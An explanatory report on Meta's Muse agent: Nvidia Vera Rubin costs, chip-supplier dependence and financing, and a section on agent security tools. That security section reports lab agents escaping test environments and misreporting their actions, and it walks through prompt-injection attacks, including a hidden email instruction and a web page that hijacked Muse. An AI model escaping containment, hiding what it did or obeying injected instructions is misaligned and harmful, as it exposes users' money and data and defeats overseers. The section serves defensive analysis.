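Nvidia claims that the storage rack can raise inference throughput by up to five times. That figure presumably applies to agents that repeatedly reuse very long contexts. An agent with a short context that fits in GPU memory would gain little. Meta said it would deploy BlueField-4, but that doesn't necessarily mean it will deploy this storage rack.

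Muse's virtual machines depend mainly on CPUs. Nvidia reports a test in which the Vera CPU ran up to 1.6 times as many agents at once as "alternative CPUs" and coordinated their work up to 2.2 times as fast. DeepInfra, a cloud company with early access to Nvidia's products, designed and ran the test. Nvidia doesn't name the other CPUs in its account, so the result is hard to generalize. If Meta could run 1.6 times as many agents on each CPU at the same cost per CPU, the cost of a user's virtual machine would fall from Morgan Stanley's estimate of $12.17 a month to about $7.60.

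Fast networks matter most for models too large for one GPU. The GPUs that share such a model exchange results many times for each token, and they are idle while they wait. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and those parameters may be on any GPU in the rack.

### Is a token really ten times cheaper?

The cost of a token depends on the price of the system as well as its speed:

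**Cost per million tokens = hourly system cost ÷ tokens per hour × 1,000,000**

Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including the building and electricity. A GPU in a GB300 rack costs $2.36, and one in the older GB200 costs $1.84. Using the hypothetical model at 80 tokens a second per user, with the speed limits above, the costs are:

- **GB300:** 10 users × 80 tokens × 3,600 seconds = 2.88 million tokens an hour. $2.36 ÷ 2.88 = $0.82 per million tokens.
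- **Rubin:** 38 users × 80 tokens × 3,600 seconds = 10.94 million tokens an hour. $3.57 ÷ 10.94 = $0.33 per million tokens.

Rubin generates 3.8 times as many tokens, but each token is only 2.5 times cheaper because the hardware costs more. With 40 users on each GPU, where speed matters less, each token would be 1.6 times cheaper. Real costs would be higher on both systems, since neither would reach its limit and both would spend time processing prompts.

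Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces a million tokens at one tenth the cost of a GB200. SemiAnalysis estimates that Rubin costs 1.94 times as much per hour, so it would have to produce about 19 times as many tokens per GPU per hour to meet that claim. On its product page, Nvidia bases the claim on Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. Nvidia doesn't give the hourly costs there, and it warns that the performance figures may change.

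The closest thing to a public test came in July 2026 from CoreWeave, which isn't a neutral party because it had worked with Nvidia for months to get the new rack running. It measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on a GB200. However, its GB200 results were from 2025, and Nvidia's software had improved a lot since then. To check how much of the gain came from the choice of comparison, Ibarra and colleagues added newer results from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark (formerly InferenceMAX). They could not verify CoreWeave's measurements.

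| Speed for each user | Gain per megawatt over GB200 with 2025 software | Gain per megawatt over GB300 with July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | Under 3 times | About 2 times |
| 150 tokens/s | About 10 times | Between 2 and 4 times |
| 200 tokens/s | About 6 times | About 4 times |
| 300 tokens/s | GB200 can't reach it | 5.4 times |

The tenfold gain CoreWeave measured applies only to one speed and to year-old software. A company choosing between systems in late 2026 would see gains closer to those in the last column. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper per token than an up-to-date GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about 3 times cheaper at 200 to 250.

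There are reasons to expect better results for Muse. CoreWeave tested DeepSeek R1, an older model, with one question and one answer at a time. Ibarra and colleagues say larger models and long agent tasks should benefit more from Rubin's memory. The test also used a pre-production rack, and Rubin's software will probably improve as Blackwell's did.

On the other hand, much of Muse's work doesn't need high speed. A user waiting for an agent to write 3,600 tokens will notice the difference, because the task would take 72 seconds at 50 tokens a second and 18 seconds at 200. But nobody is waiting when Muse reviews its memory at night, so Meta can run that work in large batches at low speed, where Rubin's advantage is smallest.

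Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in early 2027. If prices rise, Meta will save less than SemiAnalysis's estimates suggest.

Results produced under common rules would be stronger evidence than any company's own chart. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, publishes results for specified models and requires companies to document how they got them. Nvidia had also promised to submit verifiable Vera Rubin results to InferenceX by the end of September 2026.

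### What the saving would mean for Muse

If Vera Rubin made tokens 1.5 to 3 times cheaper than on GB300 systems, the GPU part of Morgan Stanley's base case would fall from $24.30 per user a month to between $8 and $16. With virtual machine and storage costs unchanged, the total would fall from $37 to between $21 and $29. The saving would be useful but far short of Meta's tenfold efficiency target.

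Electricity may matter as much as money. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia presented Rubin's headline figures for a whole 100-megawatt site instead of a single chip, ServeTheHome reported. A site's power supply is hard to increase quickly, so a company that gets twice as many tokens per megawatt can serve about twice as many people from its existing sites. With that doubling, serving a billion daily Muse users would take about 19 gigawatts instead of 38. A fourfold gain would still require 9.5 gigawatts, nearly twice the planned capacity of Meta's Hyperion site.

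Vera Rubin should also help Meta train new Muse models. Nvidia projects that it will need a quarter as many GPUs as a GB200 system to train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters in a month. This fourfold reduction is slightly more than the 3.5-fold gain in 4-bit arithmetic would provide by itself. Many companies still do part of their training with longer numbers, for which the gain may be different.

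### What it takes to move Muse

Meta has to do more than copy its models to the new racks to get the full benefit. It first has to adapt its low-level code. GPUs run small programs called kernels, each of which does one kind of calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers tailor the most important kernels to a particular chip, down to the order in which it loads data.

Moving to Rubin should be much easier than the last change of generation. Kernels written for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, did not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels unchanged. If Muse already runs on Blackwell, it could therefore start on Rubin fairly quickly, although Meta would still have to tune or rewrite kernels to get the highest speed. The next move may be harder, because Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman, the generation planned for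 2028, to need many new kernels.

Meta would also have to decide how to store the model's parameters. Rubin adds a format that takes about 3.1 bits per parameter. It divides the parameters into blocks of 512 and gives each block a table of eight values. For each parameter, the model stores a 3-bit code that points to one of the eight. In this format, the hypothetical model would shrink from 50 GB to 39 GB, and its maximum speed for one user would rise from 350 to 437 tokens a second. With 40 users, the maximum would rise by only about 5%, because the GPU would spend most of its time reading contexts.

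Splitting a large model across GPUs is a separate problem. Ibarra and colleagues use the example of Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about six Rubin GPUs in a 4-bit format, or four in the new one. Engineers can put a slice of every layer on each GPU, or put different parts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. They can also use some GPUs only for reading prompts and others only for writing responses, as CoreWeave did. The best arrangement depends on memory size and the speed of the links, so one that worked well on Blackwell may be slow on Rubin.

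Any of these changes can affect the answers. Different kernels may round numbers differently, and shorter number formats are less precise. A small numerical difference can make the model choose another token, which may change the rest of the answer. For an agent, small drops in reliability add up over a task. If each of 12 steps succeeds 99.5% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 94% of the time. At 99% per step, the task's success rate falls to about 89%. Meta would therefore need to test complete tasks, such as booking an appointment, as well as single answers.

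Old and new systems would then have to run side by side. A company normally sends a small part of its traffic to the new system, perhaps 1%, and compares errors, speed and user complaints before sending more. If the format has changed, contexts saved on the old system may not work on the new one, which would have to recalculate them. Meta would probably keep its Blackwell racks for years, since it has already paid for them and they are good enough for work that isn't urgent.

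The time this takes varies widely. CoreWeave and Nvidia spent months preparing the first rack. The London startup Ineffable Intelligence, which used Vera Rubin through Google Cloud, told Nvidia that it was "up and running almost immediately". But Ineffable was only testing its systems, and Google and Nvidia had already done much of the work. Muse has millions of users, so Meta's move would probably take months.

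### How far has Meta got?

It is unclear whether Muse runs on any Vera Rubin systems yet, and Nvidia's October announcement doesn't settle the question.

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia listed CoreWeave, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Tesla among the first buyers of the new Spectrum-6 switches, but not Meta. The list wasn't complete, so Meta may still have had some.

Meta could first move the virtual machines that run Muse's web browsing and background programs to Vera CPUs, and leave the Muse models on older GPUs. Vera CPUs run the same kind of software as the Grace CPUs that Meta agreed to deploy in February, and Aubrey says that the main versions of Linux run on Vera unchanged.

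## Which security tools might Meta use for its agents?

Meta and Nvidia have said only that they may explore two Nvidia tools: OpenShell, which limits what an agent can do, and Sentry, which monitors it. Muse already has protections that do much of what OpenShell does. Sentry would probably add more, because it runs on a separate processor that the agent can't reach.

Muse needs strong protections because of how much it can access. With the user's permission, it can use email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home applications, according to KSL. The user can revoke that access at any time, but doing so won't reverse a payment or unsend an email.

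### How an agent can do harm

An agent can simply make a mistake, such as paying the same bill twice, whereas a chatbot's mistake is usually just a wrong answer that the user can ignore. According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described how an agent of the OpenClaw type, Muse's forerunner, deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

An agent can also go beyond what the user asked. If asked to lower a phone bill, it might switch the user to a plan with much less data. In more serious cases, several leading AI labs reported agents breaking out of their test environments and reaching systems that should have been off limits, according to *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (Nvidia, 2026). Some of the agents misreported what they had done. Nvidia blames a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, rather than any single new ability.

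The third danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. This can work because the agent's model receives emails and web pages as text, just as it receives the user's request, and can't reliably distinguish information from commands. The risk grows with every account the user connects. For example, if an agent reads strangers' emails and can also make payments, a stranger might be able to use it to take the user's money.

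Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, responded to Muse's launch with a similar warning. In a statement quoted by Fast Company Middle East, she said that agents acting with little input from users could leak medical information, damage reputations or empty bank accounts.

### What protects Muse now

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, so other people's agents can't reach it. A separate program on the same machine, called Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and can allow it, block it or ask the user.

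Meta keeps passwords and payment details in separate storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. For some purchases, the payment service Link creates a card number that works only once, so the shop never receives the real one.

Users choose which apps to connect and what Muse may do in each. For example, they can let it read their email but not send any, or limit a permission to one task or a set period. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and it shows users what it has done and what it plans to do.

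Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving them without thinking. Muse therefore asks the user about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. This is sensible, but how well it protects users depends largely on which actions Meta counts as sensitive.

Privacy is a separate concern, because Meta makes its money from advertising based on personal data. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations or the contents of the virtual machine with its ad systems. By default, it can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models, though they can opt out. Meta also planned to offer a "Confidential VM" by the end of 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta couldn't read its contents. This implies that Meta can technically read the standard version.

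### Flaws that researchers found

Outside researchers found serious flaws in Muse within three months of its launch. One flaw could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, according to *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. The researcher who found it told Meta through the company's bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting flaws, and Meta strengthened its safety warnings.

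In November, the security company NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could take over the Muse agent and expose a user's private chats (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*). The German article *Meta Muse: Eine Webseite kaperte den Agenten* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the researchers also reached the stored logins, and that Muse never asked the user to approve the transfer of the chats. The attack was a laboratory test, and NebuSec said that no real users were affected and that Meta had fixed the flaws before NebuSec published its findings. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when the German article appeared on November 22.

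NebuSec's result is the more worrying of the two, because Meta had designed Muse to limit the damage if someone might take over the agent. The layers of protection probably made the attack harder, since the researchers had to combine several flaws, but they didn't stop it.

### What OpenShell does

Nvidia's OpenShell is open-source software that runs an agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only what the agent needs. It denies access by default, according to Nvidia's product page, and the company running the agent writes rules that grant specific permissions. For Muse, Meta would write these rules, presumably based on each user's choices, and OpenShell would enforce them.

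The rules cover files, network connections and programs. The agent can open only the folders on a list that OpenShell fixes when it creates the sandbox, according to Nvidia's documentation. The operator can change the network rules while the agent is running. OpenShell also controls which AI models the agent can send data to and stops the agent from giving itself administrator rights.

A program called the supervisor runs outside the sandbox and checks each outgoing request. It can treat two requests to the same service differently, for example by letting the agent read a calendar but not change it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords out of the sandbox and adds them only to requests that have passed its checks. OpenShell logs every allow or deny decision, according to Nvidia's *How Autonomous AI Agents Become Secure by Design*.

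Most of this has a counterpart in Muse:

| Job | Muse today | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the agent | Virtual machine | Sandbox |
| Checking outgoing requests | Sentinel | Supervisor |
| Protecting passwords | Separate storage | Supervisor adds them after its checks |
| Keeping a record | History shown to the user | Log of allowed and denied actions |

OpenShell's "policy prover" has no obvious counterpart in Meta's launch announcement. It uses formal logic to check whether a set of rules permits anything outside a wider boundary. For example, Meta could set a boundary that an agent with read-only access to email must never be able to send it. If some combination of permissions made sending possible, the prover would identify the action. Meta could find this useful with millions of users choosing their own permissions. But the proof covers only the permissions as the operator has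 modeled them, so it can miss a flaw in the software itself.

### What Sentry does

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, the networking processor that Meta said it would deploy, instead of on the CPU that runs the agent. It should therefore keep working even if an attacker takes over the agent's whole server. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026) describes a design in which BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent and its model. The agent needs the model to choose each step, so Sentry can stop the agent by cutting that connection.

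Part of Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. Another part inspects the server's memory to see what is running there. Sentry can then flag an agent that breaks a rule or runs unapproved software. It also uses AI models to classify the agent's messages and detect "behavioral drift", which means the agent has started to act differently than its operator intended.

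Sentry can isolate an agent automatically, within milliseconds according to Nvidia. It also sends information to the operator's security systems so that staff can investigate, and keeps its own records in a form that reveals tampering. Meta would be the operator for Muse, so its staff, not Nvidia's, would handle the alerts.

The milliseconds describe how fast Sentry reacts once it has detected a problem. Its detection and false-alarm rates matter at least as much. Suppose Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users start four sessions each, or 10 million a day, and 100 of those sessions are harmful. A monitor that caught 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. At five minutes per alert, Meta would need more than 100 people a day to check them all. Stopping every flagged agent automatically would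 interrupt thousands of harmless tasks.

### Paying a bill with both tools

Suppose that Muse ran on both tools and a user asked it to pay an electricity bill that had arrived by email. The task could go like this:

1. OpenShell starts a sandbox. Its rules let the agent read email and use the electricity company's website.
2. The agent sends the request to the model. On the way, Sentry checks that the agent is running approved software and is allowed to use that model.
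3. The model asks for a search of the inbox. The supervisor allows it and adds the login, so the agent receives the $90 bill but not the password.
4. The email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger, and the model follows it. The supervisor blocks the request, because the agent may read email but not send it. Sentry may flag the exchange as well, since forwarding messages has nothing to do with paying a bill.
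5. The agent opens the payment page. Muse shows the user the amount and asks for approval, as it does now.
6. The user approves. The supervisor adds the payment details and lets the request through.

Afterward, OpenShell's log would show what the agent tried to do, and Sentry's separate records would help investigators trace its exchanges with the model.

If the model had misread the bill and entered $900, both tools would probably have let the payment through, because the agent would have been running approved software and sending a permitted kind of request to a permitted company. The user could still have caught the error in step 5, but only by reading the amount before approving it.

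### What the tools leave to the model

OpenShell mainly limits what an agent can do, which reduces the damage when something goes wrong. Sentry also enforces some limits, but it mainly monitors the agent, which can shorten the time the agent has to do damage. How well the model reads a bill or ignores a hidden instruction depends on how Meta trains and tests the Muse models, and neither tool improves it.

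Nvidia compares its approach to the web browser, arguing that the web became safer when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page from the rest of the computer. The comparison is only partly fair, since Muse is useful largely because it can bring together things a browser can keep apart, such as a bank's page and an email page. If Meta limited Muse as strictly as a browser limits a web page, the agent could do much less for its users.

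Monitoring also reduces privacy. To inspect a personal agent's messages, Sentry has to process whatever is in them, including private emails and health information. Sentry would be especially hard to combine with the Confidential VM, which is supposed to prevent Meta from accessing what is inside. Meta would have to exempt Confidential VM users from some of the monitoring or find a way to monitor their agents without exposing their data.

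### Will Meta use them?

Meta had some connection with OpenShell before the October deal. On October 21, 凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026) listed Meta among the model makers working with Nvidia on the OpenShell reference architecture, a recommended design that combines the software with Nvidia's hardware. This may mean only that agents running in OpenShell can use Meta's models. A diagram in Nvidia's *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* (2026) shows Meta's logo among those of the suppliers of such models.

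Other companies have firmer plans to use OpenShell. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) announced on December 1 that it was coming to Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's Arc desktop agent. The announcement did not list Muse.

Meta has little reason to replace Sentinel with OpenShell, since it has already built Sentinel around Muse. Sentry looks more useful. Sentinel shares a virtual machine with the agent it controls, and both flaws described above show why a check on separate hardware could help. Meta would also already have some of the hardware, although it said it was deploying BlueField-4 for network efficiency, not security.

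Nvidia has a clear commercial interest in these tools. OpenShell is free and also runs on other companies' systems, but Sentry requires BlueField-4. The reference architecture puts the models on Vera Rubin systems and the agents on Vera CPUs, so a customer that follows it in full buys Nvidia hardware for every part of the job. The security argument may still be right, and Meta reached much the same conclusion when it put Sentinel outside the agent's control.

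For now, the extra sales from Muse would be small. Nvidia says one rack can run more than 11,000 agent environments at once. If each of Muse's 2.5 million daily users had 20 ten-minute sessions a day, as in Morgan Stanley's base case, about 347,000 sessions would be active at once on average. Those would fit in about 32 racks. Muse would need more racks at busy hours, and might also need more if its virtual machines are larger than the environments Nvidia counted. At a billion daily users, the same calculation gives more than 12,000 racks.

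## Does the deal tie Meta to Nvidia's chips?

The October deal probably ties Meta to Nvidia only a little. Neither company announced a minimum order or a promise to buy only from Nvidia, and Meta also gets AI chips from AMD and Google and designs its own. Meta depends on Nvidia, especially for training its largest models, but it already did before Nvidia bought any shares. AMD has given Meta a much stronger financial reason to buy AMD chips, since Meta can get up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if it buys enough GPUs.

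### Meta's other suppliers

Within ten days in February 2026, Meta announced large agreements with Nvidia and AMD and reportedly signed one with Google. Meta (2026) called this a "portfolio approach", which combines hardware from several partners with its own chips.

| Supplier | What Meta gets | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs, CPUs and networking | "Millions" of GPUs | Multiyear, from February 2026 |
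| AMD | GPUs and CPUs | Up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 |
| Google | Rented TPUs | Billions of dollars, reportedly | Multiyear, from February 2026 |
| Amazon | Rented Graviton CPUs | Hundreds of thousands of chips | Multiyear, from April 2026 |
| Meta, with Broadcom | MTIA chips | No comparable figure | Several generations |

The AMD agreement is Meta's largest alternative to Nvidia with a known size. AMD (2026) said on February 24 that Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of its Instinct GPUs over several generations. The first generation is a custom chip based on AMD's MI450 design and adapted for Meta's work. Morgan Stanley estimated for Muse that one gigawatt would power about 410,000 Blackwell GPUs, so 6 gigawatts would power about 2.5 million. AMD's newer chips probably need more power each, so 6 gigawatts would power fewer of them.

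AMD said it would sell up to $60 billion of AI chips under the agreement, according to Reuters' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). Meta also signed a multiyear deal to rent Google's TPUs, or tensor processing units, to develop new AI models, according to the same article, which cites The Information. The Information relied on one person involved in the talks, and both companies declined to comment. Meta was also considering buying TPUs for its own data centers from 2027, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*.

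By October, Google's TPUs were running AI models for Meta's products, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. It isn't clear whether Meta has bought any of these chips. The headline says they are in Meta's data centers, but the article's opening says only that they serve AI "in production at Meta", which would also be true of chips Meta rents in Google's data centers.

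In April, Meta agreed to rent Amazon's Graviton processors in a multibillion-dollar deal, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Inks Deal to Use Amazon’s Graviton Processors for AI* (2026). Graviton is a CPU, so it can't replace Nvidia's GPUs for training large models, but it could run agents' virtual machines. Renting from a cloud company doesn't always make Meta less dependent on Nvidia. CoreWeave, for example, rents out Nvidia GPUs.

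Meta designs its own chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), with Broadcom. A company that designs a chip for its own work can leave out features it doesn't need and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. But a chip takes years to design, and the models may have changed by the time it arrives.

Meta doesn't publish how its computing is divided among these suppliers, and there seems to be no reliable outside estimate. Four big customers, thought to include Meta, spent an average of about $8.7 billion each with Nvidia in one quarter of 2025. If Meta spent that much, it would be about 45% of the company's capital expenditure in its closest quarter. AMD's $60 billion, if spread over five years, would be $12 billion a year, less than 9% of what Meta expected to spend in 2026. Both figures are uncertain, but they suggest that Nvidia is still a much larger supplier than AMD.

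### How the AMD warrant works

AMD gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares as part of the February agreement. The price is one cent a share, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Meta would pay $1.6 million for all of them.

Meta has to earn the AMD shares by buying AMD's chips. It gains the right to the first group of shares when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt of GPUs, and to more as its purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. Before Meta can use the warrant, it also has to meet technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's stock has to reach certain prices.

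AMD's stock had passed $600 by October, a price tied to the warrant, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. That price alone doesn't entitle Meta to the 160 million shares, because AMD must also ship the GPUs. The first racks were still in testing that month, so Meta had probably earned few of the shares, if any.

At $600 each, 160 million AMD shares would be worth $96 billion, more than the $60 billion of chips AMD said it would sell. At $200, they would be worth $32 billion, still a discount of more than half on the chips. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost through dilution. A market value of about $1 trillion at $600 a share implies about 1.67 billion AMD shares, so Meta would own nearly 9% of the enlarged company.

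Nvidia paid cash for Meta's stock at the public price and announced no link between the shares and chip orders, whereas AMD is giving Meta AMD stock that is tied directly to orders. If Meta stopped buying from Nvidia, Nvidia would still own its Meta shares and Meta would lose nothing under any published term. Meta would give up some of the AMD shares if it stopped buying from AMD after 2 gigawatts, because those shares are linked to the remaining 4 gigawatts.

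That gives Meta a strong reason to keep buying from AMD, even if Nvidia's chips are somewhat better for a particular job. It also makes AMD a more credible rival when Meta negotiates with Nvidia.

### What AMD and Broadcom did in October

AMD announced that it would invest $1 billion in Meta's offering on Tuesday, October 27, the same day, New York time, that Nvidia announced its investment. At $625 a share, that amount buys 1.6 million common shares, or about 0.06% of Meta.

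Nvidia and AMD probably both bought common stock. According to EconoTimes's report on Meta's filing, they were interested in Class A common shares, not the preferred stock on sale at the same time. Their interest wasn't binding, so they could have changed their minds.

It is unclear whether Broadcom bought any shares, though Nvidia's and AMD's plans leave room for up to $1 billion from Broadcom within the three companies' combined $5 billion of interest.

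In its announcement, AMD described work with Meta that overlaps a good deal with Nvidia's. Meta had installed the first Helios systems, AMD's racks of 72 GPUs, and was testing them, according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026). AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said Helios was "now running at Meta", which is true of a system in testing but could suggest that it was already serving users.

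AMD is further along with CPUs. Meta has installed millions of AMD's EPYC processors, and some of them run the "dedicated computing" environments behind Muse, according to *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026). These environments are presumably the users' virtual machines, which account for about a third of the cost in Morgan Stanley's base case. If Meta moved them to Nvidia's Vera CPUs, AMD would lose that work.

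Meta and AMD also train recommendation models on AMD's MI350X GPUs and are improving the software for AMD's chips, according to 杨 (2026), in *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作*. AMD's GPUs could run Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. So when Nvidia promised closer engineering work on the Muse models, AMD was already doing some of the same work.

### What makes it hard to leave a supplier

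Software is usually the biggest obstacle to switching away from Nvidia's chips. Programmers write code for Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, a set of tools Nvidia has developed for about two decades. A kernel written for CUDA won't run on Google's TPUs, and may need a lot of work before it runs well on AMD's GPUs, which use AMD's equivalent, ROCm.

Software written outside Meta also tends to work best on Nvidia's chips. The programs vLLM and SGLang, for example, let people run open-weight models for many users at once. According to SemiAnalysis, their developers concentrate on making new models work on Nvidia chips from the first day, with only "passable" coverage for AMD. This affects Meta less than most companies because it can prepare its own models for AMD's chips before it releases them.

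A cheaper chip can cost more for the same amount of work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AMD chip has the same rated speed as an Nvidia chip and costs 25% less, but Meta's software reaches only 28% of that speed on the AMD chip, compared with 40% on the Nvidia chip.

- **Nvidia:** $100 ÷ 0.40 = $250 for each unit of work
- **AMD at first:** $75 ÷ 0.28 = $268
- **AMD after tuning, at 36% of its rated speed:** $75 ÷ 0.36 = $208

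The AMD chip is 7% more expensive for the same work before tuning and 17% cheaper after it. If the tuning cost $200 million, it would not be worthwhile for a company that would otherwise spend $100 million on Nvidia chips, but a company that would spend $5 billion could save more than $800 million on chips. Meta buys enough chips to justify alternatives that would be too expensive for a smaller company.

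Engineers also need experience with a supplier's hardware. Large systems break down often, and people who have run Nvidia GPUs for years know where to look for the fault. Meta has been building the same kind of experience with AMD's chips, one generation at a time. According to AMD's own account, carried in 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026), Meta first learned to operate the MI300X at very large scale, then used the MI350 series for training as well. Meta's next step is the custom MI450 chip.

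Networking can also limit Meta's choice of chips. Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs inside its racks, so Meta can't simply replace half of them with AMD's. Mixing the two companies' chips is easier across separate racks, because Nvidia's Spectrum-X uses Ethernet, which many companies support. But some Spectrum-X performance features depend on Nvidia equipment at both ends, so a mixed network might not work as well.

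Long lead times can also tie Meta to its chip suppliers, AMD as well as Nvidia. Large AI systems are ordered long before delivery because chip makers reserve factory capacity in advance and a data center needs power and cooling that suit its racks. A company that cancels an order may wait a long time for another place in the queue, and an expensive building may stand empty in the meantime. AMD argues in its account of the joint work that the companies have to settle power, cooling and networking together from the start.

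### What keeps Meta free to switch

Meta's best protection against being tied to Nvidia is software that works on several kinds of chip. Meta created PyTorch, a framework that many researchers and companies use to write AI models. PyTorch handles much of the communication with the hardware, so programmers don't have to write separate code for each chip.

Google and Meta have worked together on TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch models on Google's chips. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) explains that moving a model can be as simple as changing the word "cuda" to "tpu" in the code. Google's earlier attempt, from 2020, required much larger changes. The developers have tested TorchTPU on the 5,000 most downloaded models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

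The model should run after that one-word change, but it won't reach the chip's top speed. Its calculations may be the wrong size for a TPU, or divided among the chips in a way that suits GPUs. Engineers still have to fix this, and for a model as expensive to run as Muse Wonder, that is most of the work of switching. TorchTPU therefore makes it much easier to try a TPU but only somewhat easier to switch to one.

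Meta may have good reasons to switch. SemiAnalysis found that TPUs did up to 50% more work per dollar than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs when both used 8-bit numbers and fairly simple settings. This shows that Nvidia has to compete on price. It isn't evidence that TPUs would beat the systems Nvidia now wants Meta to buy, because the test didn't include Rubin, and both Blackwell and Rubin are faster with 4-bit numbers.

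*TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a presentation by engineers from Meta and Google, called the ability to move between chips "an operational necessity" at large scale. Using several suppliers means Meta has to tune and test its models on each kind of chip and keep staff who understand them all. It also gives less protection against shortages than the number of suppliers suggests, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their leading chips. A problem at TSMC could delay all three.

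Meta depends on Nvidia more for some kinds of work than others. It has at least three sources of CPUs for agents and uses AMD's GPUs for ranking and recommendations. Training the largest models is harder to move away from Nvidia, which The Decoder describes as Meta's usual supplier for training. But the Google rental suggests Meta was looking for an alternative for training too.

### Was Nvidia defending its sales?

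Nvidia had reason to worry about its share of Meta's spending. Google's executives hoped to sell up to about $20 billion of TPUs a year, equal to 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue. AMD's first racks had already arrived when the report that Meta was using TPUs in production came out on October 22, less than a week before Nvidia announced its investment. Working more closely with Meta's engineers was an obvious way to respond.

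The shares themselves give Nvidia little protection against losing Meta's chip orders. They carry less than 0.1% of Meta's votes, and Meta could easily have sold them to someone else. A 5% discount on a $40 billion chip order would save Meta $2 billion without requiring it to issue any stock.

The stake would also do little to offset Nvidia's loss if Meta bought chips elsewhere. If Meta moved a $10 billion order to AMD and saved $2 billion, Nvidia's 0.19% share of the saving would be about $4 million, but it would lose roughly $7.5 billion in gross profit on the order.

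Bob Lang, founder of the trading service Explosive Options, told MarketWatch that chip companies "have a vested interest" in their biggest customers being able to raise money. That broader explanation also fits AMD's investment in Meta. Both chipmakers benefit if Meta keeps building data centers, even while they compete to supply the chips. Meta planned to nearly double its computing capacity in 2026 and was building four clusters of more than a gigawatt each, according to 孙 (2026), in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*. With growth that fast, Nvidia could lose some of its share of Meta's chip purchases and still sell Meta more chips every year.

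The other explanation is that Meta was securing a supply of Nvidia's chips while keeping Nvidia's rivals as possible suppliers. The claim about rivals is well supported, since Meta accepted money from two competing GPU makers in the same offering and continued testing AMD's racks. The claim about securing supply is plausible but has less evidence. Meta may have hoped for better treatment when Vera Rubin systems are scarce, but Nvidia announced no reserved quantity or delivery date.

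On balance, Meta seems to be maintaining several chip suppliers rather than committing itself to Nvidia. The joint engineering could still make Meta more dependent on Nvidia over time. Each kernel the two companies tune for Rubin makes Muse cheaper to run on Nvidia's hardware, so to win the next order, AMD or Google has to charge less or do the same work on its own chips.

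## What is circular financing, and how much of it has Nvidia done?

In circular financing, a supplier puts money into a customer, and the customer spends it on the supplier's products. Nvidia has done a good deal of this, though probably not enough to explain most of its revenue. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 25, 2026, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (2026). Some of those companies buy very large numbers of its chips. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, most of it for one site in Ohio.

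### Vendor financing and circular financing

Vendor financing is a broader term that covers any supplier lending to, investing in or guaranteeing a customer. For example, a carmaker might lend a driver $30,000 to buy one of its cars. Few people worry about this because the driver repays the loan from wages earned elsewhere.

Financing is circular only if the money a supplier provides to a customer comes back as payment for the supplier's products. A chip maker that guarantees the rent on a customer's building is providing vendor financing, but it pays nothing unless the customer stops paying the rent. Journalists often call both arrangements circular.

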